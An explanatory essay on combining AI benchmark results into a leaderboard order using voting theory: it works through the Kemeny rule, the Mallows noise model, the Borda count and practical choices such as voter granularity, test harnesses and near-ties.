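# Can the Kemeny rule and the Mallows noise model tell which AI leaderboard orderings to trust?

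## What a leaderboard order claims and what it means to treat benchmarks as voters

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI models from best to worst by their test results. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When no simple rule can score an answer, a judge, either a person or another AI model, grades or compares the outputs. Benchmarks and judges often rank models differently, so anyone who publishes a single order has to combine their results.

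Voting theorists have studied the same kind of problem since the eighteenth century. One of their methods, the Kemeny rule, chooses the order that has the fewest disagreements with the individual votes. If there is one true order of the models, each benchmark gives a noisy reading of it, and the noise follows a particular distribution, the Mallows model, then the Kemeny order is also the one under which the observed results are most probable.

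Leaderboard publishers could use such an argument, because the top places are often close. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026 two models were roughly level at the top of it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, simply calls them "the two that top our ECI". Anyone who publishes a list with one above the other is making a claim and needs a reason for it.

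An order of ten models contains 45 such claims, one for each pair. Some may rest on every test in the collection and others on almost no evidence, but a numbered list doesn't show the difference. Epoch AI also reports uncertainty. Its *Methodology* explains that each score is the mean of a probability distribution and comes with a 90% credible interval, so a reader can see where two models' intervals overlap.

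### Averages and their scales

Leaderboards usually combine many benchmarks into one order by averaging the scores. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index. Version 4.3 is a weighted average of eleven components, with weights between 5% and 15% that the company chose. Averaging this way assumes that a point on one test is always worth the same number of points on another.

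Points on different tests are not worth the same, though. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, where the slope measures how fast scores rise with a model's capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML (39% to 59%) and 47 on ARC-AGI (25% to 72%). A plain average of the two therefore unintentionally gives ARC-AGI more than twice the influence among models in that range.

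The problem gets worse when the scores come in different units. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM MMLU, a public evaluation that records several metrics for each of the 57 subjects in a multiple-choice exam. Three older language models had the following results on formal logic.

| Metric | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
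| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
| Time in seconds (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Output length in bytes (lower is better) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 |

Suppose someone scores each model as accuracy minus time. With time in seconds, Qwen1.5 comes first with 0.17 and GPT-4 second with 0.16. With time in minutes, GPT-4 comes first with 0.64 and Qwen1.5 second with 0.48. Dividing each metric by its spread would remove the dependence on units, but that is just another exchange rate between accuracy and time.

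Gordienko and colleagues collect further objections to averaging from earlier work. A few outlier tasks can dominate a mean. Averages can mislead when test items vary in difficulty. And some criteria, such as interpretability, can only be used to rank models, so there are no meaningful differences to average.

Averaging is still reasonable when the scores share a scale and the size of the gaps matters. An average reflects that a model won by thirty points on one test and lost by one on another, while a ranking discards those margins. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch AI's approach, which falls between averaging and ranking. It fits a statistical model that places the capabilities of AI models and the difficulties of benchmarks on a single scale, so that unequal slopes no longer distort the result. This method assumes a shape for the curve relating capability to score,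 and it requires every score to lie between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena, which rate models on an open-ended scale like chess ratings.

### Benchmarks as voters

The alternative is to keep only each test's ranking of the models from best to worst and treat it as a ballot. A voter is any source that ranks the models, whether a benchmark, a single task within one, a metric such as speed, or a human or AI judge. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts anything that ranks the alternatives as a metric. Units no longer matter, since times in seconds and in minutes produce the same ballot. Both WebDev Arena and an exam can be voters.

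The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of models that appear in opposite order in the two rankings. In the formal logic table, Qwen1.5 is above GPT-3.5 in both the accuracy ranking and the time ranking, but the rankings differ on both pairs that involve GPT-4, so their distance is 2. For three models, the distance ranges from 0 (identical rankings) to 3 (reversed rankings).

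The margin of one model over another is the number of votes that rank it higher minus the number that rank it lower. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length but loses on time, so its margin is +1. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time but loses on length, so its margin is also +1. GPT-3.5 in turn beats GPT-4 on time and length, winning that pair by two votes to one. Majorities that put A above B, B above C and C above A form a majority cycle, a pattern Condorcet described in 1785. No ranking can agree with all three majorities.

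The Kemeny order is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all the votes. In the example, the order GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 has distance 0 to the accuracy ballot and 2 to each of the others, for a total of 4. The orders on the other two ballots also total 4, and the three orders that nobody voted for total 5. A minimum always exists, but several orders can share it, as the three ballots do here.

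Treating benchmarks as voters also requires deciding which benchmarks get a vote and how much each vote counts. In version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis gave two slightly older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the same overall score of 53. Fable 5.1 scored higher on AA-Briefcase (office-style knowledge work) and SciCode (scientific programming). GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had already reported that it led on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, by 33.2% to 26.2%. If each of these five components has one vote, GPT-6 Astra has a margin of +1. Under the company's own weights, the components each model wins add up to 25% of the index, so the margin is zero.

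Researchers treated benchmarks as voters well before anyone ranked chatbots. Gordienko and colleagues list early examples, including Eugster and colleagues (2012), who framed benchmarking as a search for consensus among the orders that different datasets produce, and Mersmann and colleagues (2015), who did the same for optimization algorithms and test functions. Colombo and colleagues (2022) used the Kemeny order to evaluate AI systems and, as Procaccia and colleagues note, proposed approximating it with the Borda count, which orders models by their average position across the votes.

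Rofin and colleagues (2023) packaged eight voting procedures for use on multi-task benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem (1950), which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes.

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, used the Kemeny order to rank 15 models at extracting facts from pathology and radiology reports. Mistral Small ranked first, although Llama-4 Maverick had the higher average score, 0.81 to 0.80.

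### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Someone who asks whether to trust a leaderboard order may want to know whether it would stay the same with new test questions, whether it would stay the same with different benchmarks, or whether it reflects the models' real abilities. Good evidence on one of these questions may be irrelevant to another.

Variation from fresh questions is the easiest to deal with, because statistics has standard tools for sampling error. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and shows one standard error on either side of the mean. Spaanderman and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and got 95% intervals of 0.72 to 0.90 for Llama-4 Maverick and 0.73 to 0.88 for Mistral Small. They concluded that no model had a significant advantage, which includes their Kemeny winner.

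Longer tests and more runs shrink these intervals but don't correct for differences in set-up. When Epoch AI's scores don't match other people's, it suspects the evaluation settings, such as the prompt or the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is). Test administrators often don't report these settings.

Changing which benchmarks are included can reverse an order that would hold however many questions were added to the original ones. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's full index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. Both results can be accurate because they cover different sets of benchmarks.

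Choosing tests is also partly a judgment about what matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from the domains where they expect frontier models to have the most impact. It includes chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, and deliberately omits government and real estate. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but also call it bad at software engineering. A company that wants a model to write code would have chosen different tests as voters.

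Real ability is harder to infer from a leaderboard, because benchmarks can share a defect. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why scores don't always reflect useful work: test designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, they calibrate against earlier AI rather than people, and developers sometimes train models to the test. On tasks from Epoch's office work, the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average. Hong later tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

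That result concerns level, not order, so it gives no reason to move a third model above the two leaders. Other evidence does cast doubt on the order. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and sees some signs that the makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do so more aggressively, which would inflate their models' scores relative to the rest. The benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report four new reviews of benchmarks, one graded "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four other benchmarks came with too little information for a verdict.

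The Mallows argument addresses the choice of benchmarks only if its assumptions hold. Under the Mallows model, the benchmarks are a sample from a larger supply, all scattered around one central order, which the method estimates. If the benchmarks are independent and equally noisy, another sample from that supply would probably give the same order, at least for pairs with large margins. The method cannot detect a defect that the whole supply shares. If a developer trains an AI model on the style of every popular test, that model will rise in all the benchmarks' rankings, and the benchmarks will appear to agree more than before.

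### Readings of a fact and preferences to balance

The word "vote" is also ambiguous, because votes can differ through error or through preference. Five cheap thermometers in one room will give slightly different readings because of error, and a sixth helps estimate the true temperature. Five friends choosing a restaurant can disagree without any of them being mistaken, and a sixth friend brings the group no closer to a fact. The Mallows argument needs votes that are like the thermometer readings. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is the candidate true order under which the data would have been most probable, so without a true order there is nothing to estimate.

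A useful check is whether the disagreement would disappear if each test had unlimited questions and perfect scoring. In the formal logic example it would not, because GPT-4 is both more accurate and slower than GPT-3.5, and better measurement would only make both facts more certain. The cycle is a conflict between things that a user wants. Gordienko and colleagues treat it that way, since they speak of preference rankings and look for the model that best balances the metrics. The Kemeny order may still be a fair compromise here because it overrides as few pairwise preferences as possible, but it can't be interpreted as the probable true order.

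Benchmarks of skill fall somewhere in between, and the answer depends on what the order is meant to measure. GPT-6 Astra may well be better than Fable 5.1 at mathematics and worse at software engineering, in which case neither benchmark result is wrong about its own subject. Epoch AI still combines such results into an index, which it compares to an IQ test because it aims to measure a broad capability underlying many specific skills. It accepts that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very good in its own field. For a reader who wants to know which model has more of that general capability, the software result is one measurement among many, and its departure from the others counts as noise. A reader choosing a coding assistant should look at the software result instead of a consensus.

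## Why the Kemeny order is the most likely true order under the Mallows model

Treating a benchmark's departure from the others as noise is only useful if we specify how the noise behaves. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, did so in 1785 for decisions by majority vote. He assumed that voters are looking for a correct answer and sometimes misjudge it, and he asked which answer their votes make most likely. His method for three or more options got little recognition until *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) showed that it was statistically correct and that it is what we now call Kemeny's rule.

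Condorcet assumed that one order of the options is the true one, and that each voter compares every pair and picks the better option with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. He also assumed that every judgement is independent of the others, including those by the same voter. For a leaderboard, this means that every benchmark has the same chance of ranking the better of two models higher, whether the two are close rivals or far apart. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, makes explicit the further assumption that all orders are equally likely before anyone votes. Without it, the order that makes the votes most probable need not be the most probable order. For example, a reader who already believes that a new model beats its predecessor would have to combine that belief with the votes.

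### Thirteen votes and six possible orders

Young gives an example with 13 voters and three options, which can stand for models a, b and c. Model a beats b by 8 votes to 5, b beats c by 11 to 2, and c beats a by 7 to 6. These majorities form a cycle, so at least one must be wrong.

Suppose the true order is abc. Then the 8 judgements for a over b, the 11 for b over c and the 6 for a over c were correct. That makes 25 correct judgements, each with probability p, and 14 errors, each with probability 1 − p. Since the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole set is p²⁵(1 − p)¹⁴. The same method gives the probability under each of the other five orders.

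| Supposed true order | Correct judgements | Errors | Probability of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 8 + 11 + 6 = 25 | 14 | p²⁵(1 − p)¹⁴ |
| bca | 11 + 7 + 5 = 23 | 16 | p²³(1 − p)¹⁶ |
| bac | 5 + 6 + 11 = 22 | 17 | p²²(1 − p)¹⁷ |
| cab | 7 + 8 + 2 = 17 | 22 | p¹⁷(1 − p)²² |
| acb | 6 + 2 + 8 = 16 | 23 | p¹⁶(1 − p)²³ |
| cba | 2 + 7 + 5 = 14 | 25 | p¹⁴(1 − p)²⁵ |

Each extra error replaces a factor p with the smaller factor 1 − p. The order with the fewest errors therefore has the highest probability for any p above 0.5, so we can find it without knowing p. Here that order is abc, which matches the 8–5 and 11–2 majorities and goes against only the narrowest one, 7–6.

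The error column also gives each order's total Kendall tau distance from the ballots. With 13 ballots, these majorities can only come from six for abc, five for bca and two for cab. The order abc is at distance 0 from each of the six abc ballots and 2 from each of the other seven, so its total is 5 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14.

### From pairwise judgements to the Mallows model

Condorcet's assumptions cannot all hold for voters who hand in rankings. If a voter judges each pair independently, the judgements can form a cycle, which no ranking contains. With three models and p = 0.6, this happens 24% of the time.

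Grossi describes two solutions. Young's is to keep the independence assumption and let a single vote contain a cycle. Grossi finds this defensible because a person's best guesses about each pair may well be inconsistent with one another. It makes less sense for benchmarks, which sort models by score and so can never produce a cycle.

The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957, allows only rankings without cycles. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes how such a vote could come about. The voter compares every pair, getting each one right with probability p, and starts over whenever the result contains a cycle.

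To turn this into a formula, take m models, which make M = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a vote at Kendall tau distance d from the true order. The vote has d pairs wrong and M − d right, so the voter produces it on any one attempt with probability

p^(M − d) × (1 − p)^d = p^M × ((1 − p)/p)^d

The restarts remove the attempts that contain cycles and scale up all the others by the same factor. Neither that factor nor p^M depends on which ranking the voter produced, so a single constant Z can absorb both. Writing φ for (1 − p)/p gives the Mallows model:

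probability of a vote = φ^d / Z

A voter who is always right has φ = 0, and one who guesses at random has φ = 1. For three models, one ranking is at distance 0 from the truth, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so Z = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³. Z doesn't depend on which order is true, because renaming the models doesn't change these counts.

Now take n independent votes at distances d₁ to dₙ from a candidate true order. Their joint probability is the product

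φ^d₁/Z × φ^d₂/Z × … × φ^dₙ/Z = φ^(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / Zⁿ

The denominator is the same for every candidate. Because φ is below 1, the numerator is largest when its exponent, the candidate's total distance to the votes, is smallest. The votes are therefore most probable under the candidate with the smallest total distance, which is the Kemeny order. If two orders tie for the smallest total, the votes are equally probable under both.

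The derivation assumes that voters are independent, so multiplying the probabilities of their votes adds up their distances. It also assumes that all voters share the same φ, which gives them equal weight in that sum, although a benchmark with less noise should get more. Because p is constant within a vote, every reversed pair counts as one error, whether the vote swaps two nearly equal models or two neighbors of very different quality.

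Conditioning on rankings also changes the accuracy slightly. With three models and p = 0.6, a Mallows vote still orders neighbors correctly 60% of the time, as before, but it puts the best model above the worst 66% of the time. A vote that puts the worst model above the best must also get at least one neighboring pair wrong, which makes it rarer. The Mallows model therefore makes models further apart in the true order easier to distinguish, but only by an amount fixed by φ.

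Starting again after a cycle is only a way to explain the Mallows model. No benchmark works that way, and with ten models and p = 0.6, fewer than one attempt in two million would be free of cycles. For leaderboards, the Mallows model assumes only the resulting frequencies, where rankings become less common by the factor φ with each additional pair they reverse.

### How the number of votes needed grows

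The derivation shows that the Kemeny order best explains the votes, but not that the Kemeny rule finds the truth more reliably than every other rule. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example, unrelated to rankings, where maximum likelihood falls short. The example has three possible truths, and a single observation has four possible results. The first truth gives the results probabilities of 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, the second gives 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and the third gives 1/4 to each.

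Maximum likelihood picks the third truth after any of the first three results and the second truth after the fourth. It never picks the first truth, so it is always wrong when the first truth holds. A rule that picks the first truth after the third result, but otherwise matches maximum likelihood, is right at least a fifth of the time whichever truth holds.

Under the Mallows model, no true order is special, because renaming the AI models turns any true order into any other and carries the votes along with it. The Kemeny rule, with ties broken at random, therefore has the same chance of success whatever the true order is. Caragiannis and colleagues add up a rule's chances of success over all possible true orders. Each set of votes can add at most its probability under the true order that makes it most likely, and the Kemeny rule always reaches that maximum, so no rule has a higher total.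 Since the Kemeny rule's total is spread evenly over the true orders, no rule has a higher worst-case chance of success either. No rule can therefore recover the whole true order from fewer Mallows votes than the Kemeny rule needs, at any required level of reliability.

They also prove that the number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models. They consider one pair of models at a time. The better model wins on average by at least 2p − 1 per vote, so the chance that the majority gets the pair wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. With m models, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs that the majority could get wrong. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the total risk, and a fixed number of extra votes is enough to halve it. Going from 10 models to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 110, from 45 to 4,950. At 95% reliability and the same p, their formula for a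 sufficient number of votes rises by only about 60%.

Noise raises the number of votes needed far more than the number of models does. The same formula divides by the square of 2p − 1, so lowering p from 0.6 to 0.55 quadruples the votes needed. For someone adding fifty models to a leaderboard, how well the benchmarks separate the models matters more than how many there are.

Under any rule, the number of votes needed to recover the true order grows at least logarithmically with the number of items, m. For any true order, m − 1 rival orders differ from it by one swap of neighbors, and n votes can be at most 1/φⁿ times as likely under the true order as under each rival. A longer list has more of these rivals to exclude. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) later proved that logarithmic growth is still the best possible when the votes come from several groups, each with its own true order.

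The Kemeny rule is exactly optimal, but several other methods share this growth rate, including any that returns the majority order whenever the majorities contain no cycle. Caragiannis and colleagues show that if models are ranked by counting first places, the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the number of models. The weakest models almost never come first under the Mallows model, so first-place counts give little basis for ranking them. These results assume that votes follow the Mallows model and don't cover other kinds of noise.

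This result also assumes complete votes, which leaderboards often lack because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (2020) extends the Mallows model to voters who rank only some of the options. How often each pair appears together then matters as much as the number of voters. If many pairs appear together only a few times, no method can order all of them with confidence. Even a hundred benchmarks give no direct comparison between two models if none of them includes both.

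### The top of the list and the best model

Someone choosing an AI model may care only about first place. Young showed that the model at the top of the most likely order is not always the one most likely to be best, and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate.

His 13 votes are enough to see why. The probability that a is the best model is the sum over both orders that start with a, abc and acb. These have 25 and 16 correct judgements. The orders that start with b, bca and bac, have 23 and 22. If voters are accurate, two extra correct judgements matter a great deal and abc outweighs everything else. If voters are barely better than chance, the six orders have similar probabilities, and b's pair of good orders adds up to more than a's excellent one and its poor one. Starting from equal odds for all six orders gives these probabilities:

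| p | φ | abc is the true order | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.96 | 20.5% | 34.8% | 37.1% | 28.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 37.1% | 43.2% | 45.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.43 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 20.8% | 0.1% |

When p falls below about 0.558, b becomes the model most likely to be best, even though abc remains the most likely order. The Borda count ranks b first here, since b's average position is 1.77 and a's is 1.92.

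Grossi reproduces another of Young's examples, in which the model at the top of the Kemeny order is also the most likely to be best at every noise level. The 60 ballots are 23 for abc, 17 for bca, 10 for cab, 8 for cba and 2 for bac. The Kemeny order is bca, with 76 disagreements against 80 for abc. Model b is the most likely to be best because the better of the two orders that start with b has fewer disagreements than the better of the two that start with a (76 against 80), and the same is true of the worse ones (86 against 104). The Borda count also puts b first, but it puts a second where the Kemeny order has c. The Kemeny order puts c above a because c beats a head to head by 35 to 25, while the Borda count also includes votes against b, where a gets 33 and c gets 18.

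Young gave a formula for the chance that each of three options is best, using Condorcet's version of the model, in which the truth may be a cycle. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) extends the formula to any number of options. For the 13 votes at p = 0.6, the formula gives a 45% chance that the truth is a cycle and no model is best. The Mallows model assumes the truth is never a cycle.

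*A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) proves that when the noise in Mallows votes is high enough, the Borda count finds the option most likely to be best and the group most likely to be the true top three or top five. With ten voters and ten options, the proof applies only when φ is within 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ of 1, where the noise is so high that the votes carry almost no information about the true order.

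The simulations are better evidence that the result matters. With ten voters, ten options and p = 0.55, the Borda count picked the truly best option far more often than the Kemeny order did, and almost as often as the exact calculation. Borda's advantage over Kemeny was smaller at p = 0.6. The votes were simulated from the Mallows model, so these results don't show how the two rules compare on real benchmarks.

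An option that comes first on more than half of the ballots isn't always the most likely to be best either. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that there are votes where another option is more likely to be best for any φ above about 0.71. For example, suppose ten benchmarks rank ten models and φ = 0.9. Six benchmarks put model a first and b second, and the other four put b first and a last. The remaining eight models appear in one order on half of the benchmarks and in the reverse order on the other half. The Kemeny order starts with a, but b is more than twice as likely to be best. Model b is never lower than second, while a is last on four benchmarks, which would be surprising for the best model even with this much noise.

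The maximum-likelihood order is the right choice for someone who wants the best chance of getting every position right and considers all other orders equally bad, whether they have one swap near the bottom or are completely reversed. Someone who needs one good model loses nothing if ninth and tenth place are swapped. That person should add up the probabilities of all the orders that put the same model on top, then choose the model with the highest total.

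Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that, as the number of votes drawn from a Mallows model grows without limit, the probability that both methods name the true best option approaches 1. With few or noisy benchmarks, the two methods can still pick different options.

### A best guess without a confidence level

The Kemeny order is the same for every φ between 0 and 1, so we can find it without estimating the noise. For the same reason, though, readers can't judge from the order alone how far to trust it. In the table above, abc is the most likely order in every row, while its probability ranges from 20.5% to 79.1%.

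With a single benchmark, the Kemeny order is that benchmark's ballot. For ten models and p = 0.6, the chance that a Mallows ballot matches the entire true order is about one in 4,200. The ballot is still the best guess at the true order, because every other order is less likely. The next most likely orders, which swap one pair of neighbors in the ballot, are each two thirds as likely.

Calculating the probability that the Kemeny order is the true one also requires an estimate of φ. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) describes the Kemeny order as a central value for a distribution of rankings, and the distance of the rankings from it as a measure of spread, like a mean and a standard deviation. A leaderboard that prints only the consensus order leaves out the spread. In Young's example, votes differ from abc on an average of 14/13 ≈ 1.08 pairs. The Mallows model gives that average distance when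 φ is about 0.62, and at that value abc has a 60% chance of being the true order.

With 26 votes in the same proportions, the Kemeny order and the estimated φ would not change, but the probability of abc would rise to 83%. Both figures are calculated as if φ were known exactly, although it is estimated from the same few votes, and as if the new votes were independent of the old ones.

Xia (2020), in *Optimal Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Social Choice*, notes that in the Mallows model, the votes are more likely under the order with the smaller total distance from them, by a factor of 1/φ raised to the difference between the two orders' total distances. In the 13-vote example, abc has two fewer disagreements with the votes than bca, so at φ = 0.62 the votes are 2.6 times as likely under abc. This is weak evidence for choosing abc over bca, which puts a different model first.

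Xia studies hypothesis testing, which controls how often a conclusion would be wrong. A test rejects a hypothesis only if the votes would be too surprising if it were true. When the hypothesis and its rival are each a single order, the most powerful test compares their total distances to the votes, the quantity the Kemeny rule minimizes. It rejects the hypothesis only if the rival's total distance is smaller by enough to keep false rejections below a chosen rate.

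The claim "model a is best" is harder to test, because with ten models it covers 362,880 orders. Xia proves that only some ways of setting up the question have a test that is most powerful against every alternative. The choice of starting hypothesis matters too, because failing to reject "a is best" doesn't establish it, and with few benchmarks the test may also fail to reject "b is best".

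## Turning a table of scores into votes and a consensus order

The Kemeny rule needs ballots, but evaluators publish scores, so anyone applying the rule has to convert the scores into ballots. That means deciding who the voters are, which test results to use, and how to handle near-ties and missing scores. Each decision can change which model ranks first.

### Choosing the voter

A suite contains benchmarks, a benchmark contains questions, and several judges may grade the same answer. Any of these can be the voter. AA-3D, a leaderboard with 55 tasks in which models build interactive 3D scenes, could count as one vote or 55.

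This choice can reverse a result. Suppose two models, A and B, take three suites of five tasks each. A wins two of the suites by three tasks to two, and B wins the third by five to zero. A wins two to one if each suite counts as one vote, but B wins nine to six if each task does.

Spaanderman and colleagues applied the Kemeny rule at two levels in their medical study. Within each data set, they ranked the combinations of model and prompting strategy on every variable the models had to extract, such as tumor grade, and used the rule to merge these rankings into one. They then applied the rule again across the data sets. Llama-4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Small each led two of the seven data sets, and Gemma 3 led one, so first places alone can't explain why Mistral Small won overall.

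Each question can also be treated as a ballot. If every model answers every question and answers are marked right or wrong, each ballot ranks the models that got the question right above those that got it wrong. Model A's margin over model B is the number of questions only A got right minus the number only B got right, which equals A's total of correct answers minus B's. The majorities therefore can't form a cycle, and the Kemeny order is the ordinary ranking by accuracy. Because each question counts equally, a long benchmark outweighs a short one. If B leads by 2 percentage points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and A leads by 15 on one of 100, B wins the combined vote because its lead of 20 questions is larger than A's lead of 15.

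*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) treats single test items as voters but combines the ballots with the Plackett–Luce model instead of the Kemeny rule. Plackett–Luce gives each AI model a strength and fills a ranking from the top, where each remaining model takes the next place with a probability proportional to its strength. The resulting order differed from the order by average score on about 0.5% of pairs for the Open LLM Leaderboard, 6% for HELM and 18% for LMMs-Eval, a collection of tests for models that also process images. The paper used average scores as the truth because real data has no other ground truth, so these percentages measure disagreement with averaging, not error.

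Human and AI judges may favor different models than tests with fixed answers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the larger Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge evaluates the finished work. Fable 5.2 had large gains on some other benchmarks. Adding more judged tests to the collection therefore moves the consensus toward Opus 5.5.

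Each benchmark should count as a voter if the goal is to predict how models will rank on a new benchmark, and each question should if the goal is to predict how they will rank on new questions from the same benchmark. Smaller units give more ballots, but these count as that many separate measurements only if their errors are independent, which is doubtful for near-duplicate benchmarks or repeated verdicts from one judge.

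### Choosing the test setup

A model can get very different scores on the same benchmark in different setups. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and goal by playing. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed.

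On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the Standard harness, it scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The benchmark therefore counts as a vote for Fable 5.2 if both models use the Standard harness, but as a vote for GPT-6.2 Astra if we compare their highest published scores, 100% and 79%. Reversing one vote changes the margin by two, which is enough to flip a 5–4 majority.

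ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The foundation will report results from both from now on.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, can also decide a vote. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 17.5% with the Standard harness at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at high effort, which is above GPT-6 Astra's score at low effort but below its 54.8% at high effort. More effort doesn't always help, since GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, about twice its score at low effort.

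Developers have an incentive to look for a favorable setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, retained the model's reasoning and enabled compaction. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed every game on which Opus scored below 80, and the higher score counted. The 99% comes from a procedure that uses two models, so it can't be either model's entry on a ballot.

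Each ballot should therefore use the same setup for all models, and it should be the setup the reader cares about. An evaluator who wants to show both setups can compute a separate consensus for each, because putting both ballots into one consensus would give that benchmark twice the weight of the others.

### Gaps smaller than the error

Many scores are too close for the test to separate the models. APEX-SWE tests software engineering, and Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives these results:

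| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.5% | ±6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | ±6.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 41.5% | ±6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.3% | ±6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | ±6.5 |

The ballot has ten pairs. Fable 5 clearly wins its four, but the other six compare models within 4.5 points of each other. On AA-3D, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports Elo ratings of 1,204 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1,202 for Opus 5.5. Elo is a rating scale from chess, and a two-point lead on it means winning about 50.3% of comparisons.

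The simplest approach is to keep the order of the scores, however close they are. This gives GPT-5.3 Codex a full vote over Opus 4.7 for a lead of 0.2 points, the same as Fable 5 gets for leading by more than 20. But a small lead is more likely to favor the better model than the worse one, and many small leads in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. If two models were equally good, the chance that the same one would lead on all of nine independent benchmarks would be one in 256.

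Alternatively, the evaluator can declare a tie and give each model half a vote, or drop the pair from that ballot. Both leave the margin unchanged, so they produce the same Kemeny order. Only the total distances differ, because a tie adds half a disagreement to every candidate order.

The Mallows model supports counting only the pairs a benchmark separates, if the ties form groups. Suppose a benchmark puts a first but can't separate b and c. The true ballot was either abc or acb, so we add their probabilities, which gives (1 + φ)/Z if a is truly first, φ(1 + φ)/Z if a is truly second, and φ²(1 + φ)/Z if a is truly last. The factor 1 + φ is the same in every case, so the comparison between possible true orders depends only on how many of the separated pairs each one reverses.

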